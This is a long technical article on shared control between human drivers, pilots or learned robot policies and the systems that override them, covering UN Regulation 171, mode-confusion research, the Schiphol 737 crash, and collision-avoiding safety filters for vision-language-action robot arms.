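The rules for driver assistance give the driver the last word. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that continuously help with both steering and speed. These systems must work "without limiting the driver's ability to intervene at any given time". The regulation defines a driver override as any action that temporarily intervenes in the assistance through the brakes, accelerator, transmission or steering. The driver also remains responsible throughout.

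The driver's ability to take control is harder to guarantee. UNECE warns that the better a system works, the less closely drivers are likely to supervise it. The system therefore has to monitor the driver's engagement, and if the driver ignores its warnings and doesn't take control, it must bring the car to a stop. The system can act on its own then because the driver seems unable to.

The regulation distinguishes several states for a system and its features. A feature that is switched on is either active, meaning it is assisting the driver, or on stand-by. A feature on stand-by may be ready to start or unable to start because conditions are outside its limits. If the system temporarily provides only steering or only speed control, it drops from level 2 to level 1 on the standard scale of driving automation, and the driver has to control the other.

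The rules have been moving towards letting the car do more on its own. The first series of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists as adopted, allows manoeuvres that the system starts itself and systems that don't require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. In 2026 a UN working party approved a draft second series and sent it on for a final decision. GlobalAutoRegs records a reservation from Norway's representative, who thought the extensions might bring assistance too close to automated driving. A proposal from May 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would set requirements for detecting a system's limits and for transitions between its features.

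### Should the monitor have the last word on everything?

The main argument for giving a monitor authority over every control is that nobody can verify the policy, which is why there is a monitor at all. A driver has the last word partly because the driver is responsible and may notice something the car has missed. A policy may also have better information than the monitor, but it can't be responsible. With full authority, the monitor could also override every control when its braking and the policy's steering would be unsafe together, and leave the steering to the policy the rest of the time.

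The main objection to giving the monitor full authority is that it may not be able to control the car safely. A monitor with only forward-facing sensors could swerve into a car it can't see. Adding sensors and a steering fallback makes the monitor more complicated, and so harder to verify and trust. If a monitor with full authority is wrong, nothing else in a driverless car can correct it.

Which argument is stronger depends on the dimension. Suppose that the monitor is right in a fraction p of its disagreements with the policy about one control, and the policy is right in the rest. Let C_M be the cost of following the monitor when it is wrong, and C_P the cost of following the policy when it is wrong. Giving the monitor the last word is better on average if

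p > C_M / (C_M + C_P).

If failing to brake does 20 times as much harm as braking unnecessarily, the monitor should have the last word on braking even if only 5% of its interventions are necessary. But an unnecessary swerve can be as harmful as a missed one. When it is, the monitor should have the last word on steering only if more than half of its interventions are necessary.

This calculation favours monitors that control the brakes, but it treats each control separately. Unnecessary braking does little harm unless the car is pulling out in front of faster traffic. A designer can therefore make the monitor's authority over steering depend on what it can do in the current state. The monitor could have the last word on steering when its sensors show that the next lane is free and its steering fallback has passed the safety check. In other states, it would have to keep the car slow enough,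 and far enough from other vehicles, that braking alone is enough.

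## Mode confusion in drivers and pilots

When authority over the steering changes with the situation, anyone sharing control has to keep track of who is in charge of it, and people often lose track. Most research on this comes from airline cockpits and cars with several driver-assistance functions.

A mode is a state of the machine that determines which controller handles each action dimension, and how. In adaptive cruise control, a car sets its own speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead, while the driver steers. If the driver also switches on lane centring, the car steers too. The psychologists Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots keep up with such changes. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, summarise Sarter and Woods's idea of mode awareness as knowing which automation is active, how well it performs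 and what is left for the person to do. Mode confusion is acting on a false belief about which controller is in charge of what. The researcher Earl Wiener noted in 1989 that pilots in this position ask "What is it doing now?"

### A definition that a computer can check

John Rushby, and separately Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, made the idea precise by describing the machine and the user's understanding of it in the same way, as a set of states with rules for moving between them. Let m be the machine's actual state and n the state the user believes it is in. When an event e occurs, the machine moves to δ(m, e) and the user's belief moves to η(n, e). Let c list who controls each dimension in a given state. The two models start in the same state and receive the same events. Mode confusion is possible if some sequence of events leads to a pair (m, n) with

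c(m) ≠ c(n).

The user's model of the machine can be much simpler than the machine itself. A driver doesn't need to know how cruise control measures distance, as long as the driver's model always matches the machine on who controls what.

Suppose a car has cruise control and lane centring, each toggled by its own button. The car has four states: both functions on, only cruise control on, only lane centring on, or neither on. The driver believes that tapping the brake cancels both functions, but it cancels only cruise control and leaves lane centring on.

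| Event | What is actually on | What the driver believes is on |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Both | Both |
| Driver taps the brake | Lane centring | Neither |
| Driver presses the lane-centring button | Neither | Lane centring |
| Driver presses the cruise-control button | Cruise control | Both |
| Driver taps the brake | Neither | Neither |

After the first tap, the mistake is fairly mild, because the driver is steering a car that is also steering itself. But when the driver presses the button to switch lane centring back on, they switch it off. If they then relax their grip, nobody is steering. The second tap on the brake makes the driver's belief correct again, so they may never discover that it was wrong.

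Pairing the four actual states with the four the driver might believe the car is in gives 16 combinations. Eight of them can occur in this car, and in four of those the driver is wrong about the steering. In two of those four, the driver believes the car is steering when it isn't. A program can list the possible combinations for a much more complicated machine before anyone drives it.

The definition covers a driver who misunderstands the rules but notices every event. A driver can also know the rules but miss an event, such as their own foot brushing the brake. To include this case, the checker leaves the missed event out of the sequence that updates the driver's belief. A learned policy that isn't told about an override is in a similar position. The method also needs a realistic model of what drivers believe, which can only come from asking or observing them.

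### What drivers expect after an intervention

Kim and colleagues surveyed 838 licensed drivers online between December 2022 and February 2023, asking who would mainly control the speed, distance and steering after an intervention. Most lived in the United States or Britain. About half had used adaptive cruise control, and a third had used lane keeping.

Three of the questions concerned partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. There was one question each for the driver braking, turning the steering wheel and pressing the accelerator. The other four questions covered the same three interventions and a takeover request under conditional automation, in which the driver can look away until the car asks them to take over. The table shows how many respondents said that the driver would be in control afterwards.

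| Event | Speed, partial | Steering, partial | Speed, conditional | Steering, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes | 87% | 77% | 83% | 52% |
| Driver turns the wheel | 46% | 94% | 43% | 85% |
| Driver presses the accelerator | 86% | 44% | 82% | 41% |
| Car requests a takeover | Not asked | Not asked | Over 90% | Over 90% |

Most respondents agreed on who would operate the control the driver had just used, but they often disagreed about the other one. After the driver turned the wheel, for example, they split almost evenly on who would control the speed. Fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know".

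Kim and colleagues compared the answers for partial automation with the owner's manuals of nine car brands. In all nine, braking cancels cruise control, as most respondents expected. The brands differ on whether braking also cancels lane keeping, so the four-state car is plausible. When the driver steers, only five brands switch off lane keeping, although 94% of respondents expected the driver to be steering, and none stops controlling the speed, although nearly half expected the driver to take that over too.

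These mismatches probably overstate how confused drivers are. Respondents judged who "mainly" performs each task, and many lane-keeping systems only assist the driver, so "the driver" can be a reasonable answer even when the system is on. Respondents also read in the survey's introduction that certain actions may turn the automation off, which may have encouraged the same answer. And they were describing an imaginary car, so their answers can't show whether they understood their own. But the answers do show that drivers don't already share one set of rules that a manufacturer could adopt.

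### Confusion on real roads

*Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies that also observed mode confusion in people while driving. Mica Endsley, a specialist in situation awareness, recorded six months of driving a Tesla Model S and found that mode confusion was the most frequent problem. The automation lever was directly below the turn-signal lever, so the car sped up several times when she meant to change lanes.

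In 2020, Kyle Wilson and colleagues published a study of 21 drivers in the same model of car. Several believed that the car was steering and controlling its speed when it was only controlling its speed, or doing neither. They often learned of the mistake from the researcher in the car or from the car's unexpected behaviour rather than from the display. One man noticed that he was having to keep the car in its lane himself, and only then saw that the automation symbol was missing. According to van der Ploeg and colleagues, none of the confusion in these road studies led to a hazard. However, a few dozen drivers accompanied by researchers are too few to show how often confusion causes crashes.

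Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, studied 16 drivers on a highway in Gothenburg, Sweden. Their Volvo offered manual driving, partial automation and what appeared to be conditional automation. In the third mode, a person hidden in the back seat drove the car, which is known as the Wizard of Oz method. Each participant drove for about 45 minutes, received roughly eight takeover requests and used two different displays.

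Five of the drivers took their hands off the wheel during partial automation, although the researchers had told them to keep hold of it. Three did the opposite and held the wheel during conditional automation. Another three accidentally switched off partial automation by pressing a pedal and didn't understand why it had stopped. Drivers also tried 19 times to start conditional automation when it was unavailable.

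The takeover requests caused less trouble. Three drivers were unsure which mode the car was in after their first request, but nobody was unsure after later ones. Two of the three had expected the car to go back to partial automation, its previous mode, but it returned to manual driving. A study of sixteen people on one route can show what kinds of mistakes occur, but not how common they are. All sixteen were also new to the car, so some of the mistakes might disappear with practice.

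### An accelerator that needed a hand on the wheel

Van der Ploeg and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested a BMW 740d on roads around Düsseldorf. They listed eight modes, from no assistance to Personal Pilot, which drives the car in motorway queues at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver do other things.

In one test, Personal Pilot had been on for a few seconds when the traffic ahead sped up and the car prompted the driver to take over. He pressed the accelerator to the floor, but the car didn't respond. The pedals have no effect in this mode until the car detects a firm grip on the steering wheel, and his hands were only touching it. He believed he had control of the speed, but he could only get it by taking over the steering as well.

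The car was following the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which allows the accelerator to switch off such a system only if the driver is also holding the wheel. Without this requirement, a driver could take control of the speed and leave nobody steering. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that the car could at least have responded to the pedal with a spoken warning to grip the wheel.

They also found that the owner's manual did not match the car. From the manual, they had expected the hands-free version of partial automation to start by itself when conditions allowed, but the display only showed that the function was ready, and it started when the driver let go of the wheel. Even a driver who had studied the manual would therefore have misunderstood how the function starts. These observations come from a few test drives in a single car, by drivers who were looking for problems.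 They can show that a fault exists, which a regulator needs to know before approving a car, but not how many owners would run into it.

### Measuring a false belief

Mode confusion is hard to count because nobody can observe a belief directly. Researchers often infer it from behaviour, and Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, call for more discussion of how robust these assessments are. In Gothenburg, for example, drivers' hands left the wheel 11 times during partial automation. In two of these cases, the hands hovered next to the wheel as if the driver was testing the system, and a driver who is doing that may know exactly which mode the car is in.

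Another method is to ask drivers whether the car's information is clear and unambiguous. TNO (2023) developed a nine-item questionnaire for this, using 99 people online and then 23 in an experiment. Hogema, van Weperen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear and Unambiguous HMIs*, tested in a driving simulator whether it could distinguish poor, intermediate and good displays. Such a questionnaire can help a regulator compare designs, but it measures only how clear a display seems to drivers, who may still misread a display they find clear.

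The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV came closer to measuring what drivers believe about the mode. According to van der Ploeg and colleagues, SWOV paused a virtual-reality driving simulation and asked participants which mode the car was in. Researchers can then compare each answer with the actual mode, but the interruption may prompt drivers to think about the mode when they otherwise wouldn't have.

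### Turkish Airlines Flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine of the 135 people on board. In its 2010 report, the Dutch Safety Board traced the start of the accident to a radio altimeter, an instrument that measures height above the ground.

Two automatic systems were flying the approach. The autopilot controlled the aircraft's pitch (how far the nose pointed up or down) and so kept it on the glide path, the sloping line down to the runway. The autothrottle controlled the engines and was supposed to hold the speed the crew had selected.

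At about 1,950 feet, the left altimeter wrongly showed −8 feet. The autothrottle used this reading, so it switched to the mode meant for the last moments before touchdown and reduced the engines to idle. The autopilot used the right altimeter, which was working, and kept following the glide path.

Idle engines looked normal at first, because the aircraft had joined the glide path from above and had to lose both height and speed. The engines should have sped up again when it slowed to the selected 144 knots, but they stayed at idle. A slower wing produces less lift unless it meets the air at a steeper angle, so the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the glide path. This increased drag and slowed the aircraft further.

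The stall warning came at about 460 feet. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward and the captain then took over the controls, but the autothrottle was still on and pulled the levers back to idle. By the time the crew applied full thrust, nine seconds after the warning began, the aircraft had stalled and was too low to recover.

Dividing the controls hid the problem because the autopilot compensated for the autothrottle's error. If a single controller had failed completely, the aircraft would have left the glide path and the crew would probably have noticed quickly. Instead, the aircraft stayed on the glide path while its speed fell. As at Nagoya, a check of the flight path alone would have found nothing wrong at first.

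The accident also shows a gap in the definition of mode confusion. The crew knew that the autothrottle controlled the engines, but they wrongly expected it to hold the speed. The list c therefore has to include each controller's current target as well as the dimensions it controls. The crew also missed the change of mode, although the word "RETARD" on their display indicated it.

Mode confusion was only part of the explanation. The Board also concluded that the crew should have abandoned the landing at 1,000 feet because the approach was not yet stable. Pilots follow the rule of abandoning an unstable approach partly because it works even when they don't know what has gone wrong.

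### Reconstructing the mode after a crash

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. In a preliminary report, however, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*; ABC13 Houston, 2026, *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph*).

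Mode confusion has not been officially established in this case. The driver might have mistaken the mode, pressed the wrong pedal or given the police a false account. But the case illustrates how little it means to say such a system is "on". In the partly automated cars that Mueller and colleagues surveyed, pressing the accelerator overrides the automation only until the driver releases the pedal. If the software keeps steering in the meantime, the driver controls the speed while the car controls the steering, so "on" and "overridden" are both partly true.

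Condon reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has stepped up a separate inquiry that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million Teslas. The inquiry began after crashes in fog and similar conditions, in which the software had not warned drivers that they needed to take over. In such a case, a driver can know which mode the system is in but wrongly believe that it can still handle the conditions.

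### Better displays

The obvious remedy is to show drivers whether they or the car is in control. In *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding*, Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) tested 45 dashboard designs on 1,080 people who had used both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. The designs combined three ways of displaying cruise control, five of displaying lane keeping and three of telling drivers to hold the wheel. Each person saw one still image and answered questions about it.

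The drawings of cruise control and lane keeping did not significantly affect who people thought was in control. Answers varied widely for every design. For example, more than 30% said the car was fully in control of speed and distance, while more than 8% said the driver was.

Telling drivers to hold the wheel worked better than showing them what the car was doing. Without the instruction, 82.5% correctly said that drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. An icon raised this to about 88%, and an icon with the words "Keep hands on steering wheel" to about 94%.

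Every image in the experiment contained the same two small symbols for cruise control and lane keeping, and both functions were always on. The experiment therefore compared drawing styles and couldn't show whether a display helps drivers notice that a function has switched off. The road studies are more relevant to that question, and their results are discouraging. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson report that drivers in Wilson's study missed an accidental switch-off even though the car made a sound and changed the display.

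Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, observed and interviewed drivers using different automated modes and found that they made errors with every display. They concluded that drivers' preconceptions about the automation were a major cause, and that better displays alone would not solve the problem.

### One rule for cancelling everything

Another remedy is to make every intervention have the same effect. If braking, steering and pressing a button all return the whole car to manual driving, drivers have only one rule to learn. In the Delft survey, more than 90% of respondents expected the driver to control everything after a takeover request, which gives the idea some support in that case. Kim and colleagues recommend that all the automation switch off after such a request, and that cars follow consistent rules in general. They did not test whether this reduces confusion.

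The Gothenburg car is a partial test because it already worked this way. Pressing the brake during partial automation returned the whole car to manual driving, as did a takeover from conditional automation. This rule is simple, but it doesn't help a driver who misses the event that triggers it. Three drivers switched off partial automation by accident without understanding why, and two were surprised that a takeover didn't bring it back.

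The rule also makes an accidental tap on the brake more serious, because the driver loses steering assistance along with cruise control. And it conflicts with cooperative steering, which may make drivers more willing to intervene.

### Fewer modes

Removing modes gives drivers less to confuse. A car with n functions that drivers can switch on and off independently has 2ⁿ possible states, so four functions give 16. If drivers could only switch all the functions on or off together, there would be two states.

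The best direct evidence comes from an experiment by Anna Feldhütter and colleagues, which Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson summarise. Participants who alternated between partial and conditional automation lost track of the mode more often and made more errors than when they had only partial automation. The experiment compared two modes with one, so it doesn't show how much drivers would benefit from reducing a car's modes from eight to six.

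In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) consider strict limits on the number of modes impractical, because regulations and manufacturers' designs vary so much. Their survey suggests that many drivers have a more basic problem, which is that they don't know what driver assistance features their car has. They asked 1,487 owners of recent cars in the United States whether their car had adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Both were standard on every car in the sample, but 17.1% said theirs had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it had no lane keeping.

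An owner who doesn't know a function exists may be startled when it steers the car. The opposite mistake, relying on a function the car lacks, is probably more dangerous, but this survey couldn't detect it because every car had both functions. Owners who were correct and confident tended to mention previous use of the functions, clear feedback from the car or an explanation from the dealer. Those are associations, and Mohammad and colleagues say guided first use and clearer feedback still need testing.

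### Making the remaining mistakes less dangerous

No remedy removes every false belief, so a designer can also try to ensure that the likely ones do little harm. In the four-state car, the dangerous step came when the driver pressed a button to switch lane centring on and switched it off instead. Suppose the car has separate buttons for on and off. After the first tap on the brake, the driver still wrongly believes that lane centring is off. But pressing "on" leaves it on, and the driver's belief is correct again. No sequence of events can lead this driver to believe that the car is steering when it isn't.

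The same reasoning applies to whether braking should cancel lane centring. In the Delft survey, 77% of respondents expected the driver to be steering after braking in partial automation, and most of the rest expected the car to be. Cancelling lane centring matches the majority's expectation, but drivers who expect the car to steer may leave it with nobody steering. Keeping lane centring on may be safer, although it confuses more people, because the majority would be steering a car that is also steering itself.

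However, if a driver doesn't know that lane centring is on and swerves around something in the road, the motor may pull the wheel back towards the middle of the lane, as happened in the early tests of haptic steering. Leaving the function on is therefore safer only if the driver can easily overpower it.

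## What a trained policy does when it is not told of the override

A driver who misses a change of mode may act on a false belief about who is steering. A learned policy with fixed weights can be in a similar position when the monitor replaces part of its action without sending it a signal. Even if the policy has no beliefs about modes, its next action can still depend on the replaced part, which was never carried out.

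The clearest examples are robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the sponge into the basket", and outputs movements for the arm. Most VLAs learn by imitating recordings of people operating an arm by remote control. Each action usually has seven dimensions: three for moving the hand, three for rotating it and one for the gripper.

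### Mode confusion without beliefs

Mode confusion occurs when a machine's actual state differs from the state its user believes it is in. A policy's nearest equivalent to a belief is its memory. This includes anything it carries over from one step to the next, such as a list of its recent actions, the internal state of a recurrent network, or the unexecuted part of a plan. If the policy updates its memory with the proposed action a, but the executed action was u, the memory describes a history that didn't occur.

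A designer can test whether the false record matters by running the policy twice on the same camera image, once with a in its memory and once with u. If the outputs differ, the record affects what the policy does. The test does not require deciding whether the policy believes anything.

The comparison with mode confusion fails for a policy without memory. If the policy uses only the current images and joint angles, its output does not depend on who moved the arm, and it has no representation of who is in control that could be wrong. It may still fail after an override if the arm has reached a position unlike those in its training, and correcting the record would not prevent that.

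### A record of actions that never happened

Suppose a policy receives its last five actions as an input. It has proposed lowering the hand by 1 cm at each step, and the monitor has blocked all five movements because a box is in the way. The proposed actions add up to a descent of 5 cm, but the camera image shows that the hand hasn't moved. In the training recordings the arm nearly always moved as commanded, so the policy was trained on few, if any, examples of this mismatch. It might keep trying to descend, or it might close the gripper in mid-air.

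After a partial override, the record is right about some dimensions and wrong about others. For example, if the policy told the gripper to close at the fifth step, the gripper did close, but 5 cm too high.

Recording the executed action instead of the proposed one makes the record accurate, but it also adds the monitor's actions, which may be very different from the movements in the training recordings. An inaccurate record can cause similar problems for a language-model agent. If a hook moves a file into a sandbox and the agent's transcript still shows the original path, the agent may later look for the file in the wrong place.

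### Plans made before the override

Many VLAs output an action chunk, a list of actions for the next several steps. The arm executes some of these actions before the policy plans again. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, explain that chunks make the movement faster and more consistent. Most of these policies execute the same preset number of actions from each chunk, according to *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026).

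The later actions in a chunk assume that the earlier ones took place. Suppose a ten-step chunk lowers the hand by 1 cm per step for six steps, closes the gripper around a cup at the seventh and then lifts. The monitor stops the descent after 3 cm but leaves the policy in control of the gripper. The gripper closes 3 cm too high, and the hand rises empty. At 20 steps per second the whole chunk takes half a second, and the policy doesn't use a new image until it plans again.

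The arm could discard the rest of the chunk whenever the monitor intervenes, but computing a new one takes time. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a VLA took 243 milliseconds to compute one chunk on their hardware. That averages about 30 milliseconds for each of the chunk's eight actions, which is fast enough for 20 steps per second. If every step triggered a new chunk, the arm would spend most of its time waiting.

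Real-time chunking avoids pauses by computing the next chunk while the arm is still executing the previous one. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) explains that the new chunk has to be compatible with the old one, so the policy treats the next few actions as already settled. The robot model in *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026) gives these actions full weight because they are "guaranteed to be executed". An override breaks that guarantee. If the monitor blocks five settled actions that would each have moved the hand 4 mm to the left, the new chunk starts 2 cm to the left of the actual hand. The chunk after that uses a newer image, so the policy can recover if the monitor has stopped intervening.

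### Integral windup

Engineers know a similar problem, integral windup, from much simpler controllers. Many controllers have an integral term, a running total of the error over time. When friction or a heavy load keeps an arm slightly short of its target, the total grows until the controller pushes hard enough to get it there. But if a monitor is holding the arm back, the total keeps growing even though pushing harder can't help, and the arm lurches when the monitor releases it.

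Suppose a controller moves a robot's hand towards a target at a speed of

a = e + 0.5I,

where a is in centimetres per second, e is the remaining distance in centimetres, and I is the running total of e over time. The hand is 10 cm from the target, with I = 0, when the monitor stops it for four seconds to let a person reach past. During the stop I grows to 40, so the proposed speed rises from 10 to 30 cm/s.

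When the monitor releases the hand, it sets off at 30 cm/s. The total starts to shrink only after the hand has passed the target, so the hand overshoots by 13.5 cm. If I had still been zero, the hand would have set off at 10 cm/s and overshot by about 2 cm. (Both figures assume that the arm reaches the commanded speed instantly.)

The standard remedy, anti-windup, comes in two main forms. The simpler one freezes the total while the override lasts. The other, back-calculation, corrects the total by the difference between the executed and proposed speeds:

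rate of change of I = e + k(u − a).

With k = 1 second, the stopped hand has e = 10, u = 0 and a = 10, so the total stays at zero. Freezing the total requires a signal that an override is in progress, and back-calculation requires the executed value. In a partial override, the designer applies the correction only to the dimensions that the monitor replaces.

A VLA without memory has no running total to wind up. A recurrent policy could learn to keep one, for example if pushing harder on a stuck object tended to work in training. Windup would be harder to fix there, because the designer may not know which numbers in the network's memory to freeze. The motor controllers that carry out the executed action receive the monitor's commands as their targets, so an override doesn't leave them with a growing error.

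### Filters that leave the gripper to the policy

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced AEGIS, a safety filter that works with an existing VLA without retraining it. A vision-language model identifies the object most likely to be in the way. Depth cameras locate that object, and AEGIS encloses it in the smallest ellipsoid that fits. A second ellipsoid represents the robot's hand. The barrier function h is the distance between the two ellipsoids, and at each step AEGIS replaces the VLA's action with the nearest one that satisfies the control barrier function condition. This takes about a third of a millisecond.

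In AEGIS's equations, the condition depends on how the hand moves and rotates but not on the gripper command, so the projection is a partial override that leaves the gripper command unchanged.

*WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) makes this division explicit. Its filter can change all six motion dimensions, but the gripper command still comes from the policy. WBAG protects the whole arm as well as the hand, and it treats every object not involved in the task as an obstacle. AEGIS, by contrast, considers only one obstacle and can miss a collision with the elbow.

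A filter that calculates distances can't determine when to grasp or release a cup, which is a good reason to leave control of the gripper to the policy. But the policy may open the gripper at the wrong moment. The filter that Park, Zhang and colleagues built stops the hand in an emergency by setting its movement and rotation to zero, but the policy can still open the gripper.

### Closing the gripper changes what has to be safe

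The gripper command affects WBAG even though the filter never changes that command. Before a grasp, the filter has to keep the robot's moving parts away from obstacles. Once the gripper has closed around an object, the filter must keep that object away from obstacles too.

Suppose a milk carton stands 5 mm from a bottle, and the filter requires a clearance of 1 cm. The robot's hand approaches from the other side and stays well clear of the bottle, so the state is safe. Then the policy closes the gripper. The carton now counts as part of the robot and is too close to the bottle, even though nothing has moved towards it. The policy has taken the robot out of the safe set using the gripper, a dimension that the monitor doesn't control.

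Zhen and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the filter keeps the robot in the safe set as long as it holds nothing the whole time or holds the object the whole time. They note that the proof doesn't cover the change from one to the other. If the robot is still in the safe set for the larger group of constraints after the grasp, the guarantee applies again from that moment. The filter that actually runs is less strict than the ideal one because it checks a limited number of possible contact points and can relax its constraints, at a penalty, when it cannot satisfy them all.

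A monitor with authority over the gripper could keep it open until the carton had enough clearance. But the robot would then never pick up this carton, because it would have to grasp or push the carton to move it away from the bottle. The designer would have to accept a smaller margin during the grasp, or have the robot move the bottle first.

### Results on SafeLIBERO

Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO to test such filters in simulation. It adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 tasks from an existing benchmark, LIBERO. The tasks form four suites of four. Spatial varies where the objects are, Object varies which object the robot has to move, Goal varies what the robot has to do, and Long requires several steps, such as putting two items in a basket. Each task has one version with the obstacle near the target and another with the obstacle in the arm's path. Each version has 50 randomised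 episodes, which makes 1,600 in total. A collision doesn't end an episode, so a robot can hit something and still complete the task.

The table shows the results for the VLA π0.5 when it could both move and rotate the hand.

| Suite | Collision-free, no filter | Collision-free, AEGIS | Task completed, no filter | Task completed, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
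| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

AEGIS raised task success on three suites, partly because a robot that knocks things over often blocks its own way to the target. On the Long suite, it prevented many collisions but lowered task success by eight percentage points.

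Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which the arm could only move the hand, not rotate it. In that version, AEGIS raised the collision-free rate from 18.7% to 77.9%, task success from 50.9% to 68.1%, and success on Long from 35.8% to 43.8%. The restriction alone had lowered the unfiltered policy's success on Long from 54.3% to 35.8%. Because the policy couldn't rotate the hand, this version doesn't test a filter that overrides movement and keeps the policy's rotation.

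Zhen and colleagues used the same tasks and policy but a stricter safety measure, which counted an episode as unsafe if any object the robot didn't need to touch moved by more than 1 cm. Scene safety was 97.38% with WBAG and 21.25% without a filter. The robot completed the task safely in 59.38% of episodes with WBAG and 19.00% without a filter. The simulator told the filters which objects belonged to the task, so the test didn't measure errors in identifying them.

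Counting both safe and unsafe successes, the unfiltered policy completed the task in 58.6% of episodes, and the policy with WBAG completed it in 60.1%. The filter made almost all the successes safe but barely increased their number. On Long, total success fell from 56.3% to 51.0%.

Park, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on Long. With a stationary obstacle near the target, their filter lowered task success from 58.5% to 49.0%, while safe success rose from 13.5% to 35.0%. A simpler filter in the same experiment, which avoided one fixed obstacle, didn't lower task success. Their own filter treats every object as an obstacle when it can't identify which one the policy is reaching for, which may account for some of the drop in task success.

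### Pushing the arm into unfamiliar positions

Hu and colleagues observed that the arm sometimes avoided the obstacle but then failed the task. Avoidance could push the hand into positions that were rare in the training data, such as unusually high above the table, where the policy behaved erratically and didn't recover. This problem, called distribution shift, can affect even a policy without memory because it doesn't require a false record or an outdated plan. A long task gives it more chances to occur, which fits the results on Long, although the benchmark scores don't establish the cause.

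Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested this explanation on a real robot arm. They trained two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, to put a sponge into a basket and to close a drawer. In every trial an obstacle blocked the direct path. Some versions learned only from ordinary demonstrations. Others learned from the same number of more varied demonstrations, which showed either curved and offset paths with no obstacle or several ways of avoiding one. The table shows how often the robot completed the task in 20 trials per condition.

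| Policy and task | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, filter | Varied paths, filter | Avoidance, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The robot hit the obstacle in every trial without the filter, even when it completed the task, and never hit it with the filter. But with the filter on, π0.5 almost always failed the task unless it had learned from varied demonstrations. The policies with varied training received no signal about the filter either. So for these tasks, a policy doesn't need to be told about the override if it has learned what to do from the places where the override leaves it.

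The varied demonstrations may also have helped by teaching the policy several paths, so that it could take one the filter allowed. A policy that has learned only the direct path can keep pushing towards the obstacle while the filter pushes back, leaving the arm stuck. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of familiar positions. Varied training didn't replace the filter, however. When Huang and colleagues removed it from two such versions of π0.5, the policies avoided collisions in 80% and 65% of sponge trials, and in only 50% and 35% when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

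The monitor can also guide the arm back to the policy's planned path. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding a route around the obstacle. On SafeLIBERO, its safe success rate was 49.7%, compared with 47.2% for AEGIS. With only ten episodes per task, a difference that small could easily be chance.

### Telling the policy about the override

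A VLA trained on ordinary demonstrations can't use information about which dimensions the monitor has replaced, what values the monitor executed and what it will do next. If a designer adds an input that is 1 during an override and 0 otherwise, that input will be 0 in every demonstration, so the policy never learns what a 1 means. Setting it to 1 during deployment would only give the policy another unfamiliar input.

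Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, fine-tuned a VLA to use similar information. The model learned to plan its next chunk around the actions that the arm would execute while it planned. They gave it the first few actions of a recorded chunk, varying the number, and trained it to predict the rest. Its original training had not included such an input. In tests of building boxes and making espresso, it performed about as well as an earlier method that needed more computation for each chunk.

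The same input could carry the monitor's values for the replaced dimensions, so that the policy plans around what the arm will actually do. Black and colleagues did not test this, and the training data would be harder to produce. In their method, both parts of a chunk come from the same recording, so the demonstrator did continue from those actions. If a designer changes a recorded movement to what a monitor would have done, the rest of the recording no longer fits, because the arm would have been somewhere else. The designer needs new demonstrations that continue from the overridden positions, or a simulator that can produce them. AEGIS would also lose one of its main advantages, that it works without retraining the VLA.

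*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) describes a way to pass corrections to the policy without retraining it. Models such as π0.5 start with a chunk of random numbers and refine it into actions over about ten rounds. After each round, a safety filter predicts the hand's path, corrects any movements that would bring it too close to an obstacle, and returns the chunk for the next round. The filter changes only the hand's movement, but the model can adjust the rotation and the timing of the gripper to match before the arm executes anything. This resembles letting the policy choose again after the monitor has set its values.

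The method from English and colleagues completed 76.8% of the Long tasks, compared with 43.8% for AEGIS. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of their method, because the AEGIS figure comes from the version in which the arm couldn't rotate the hand. Their method also took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them with cameras.

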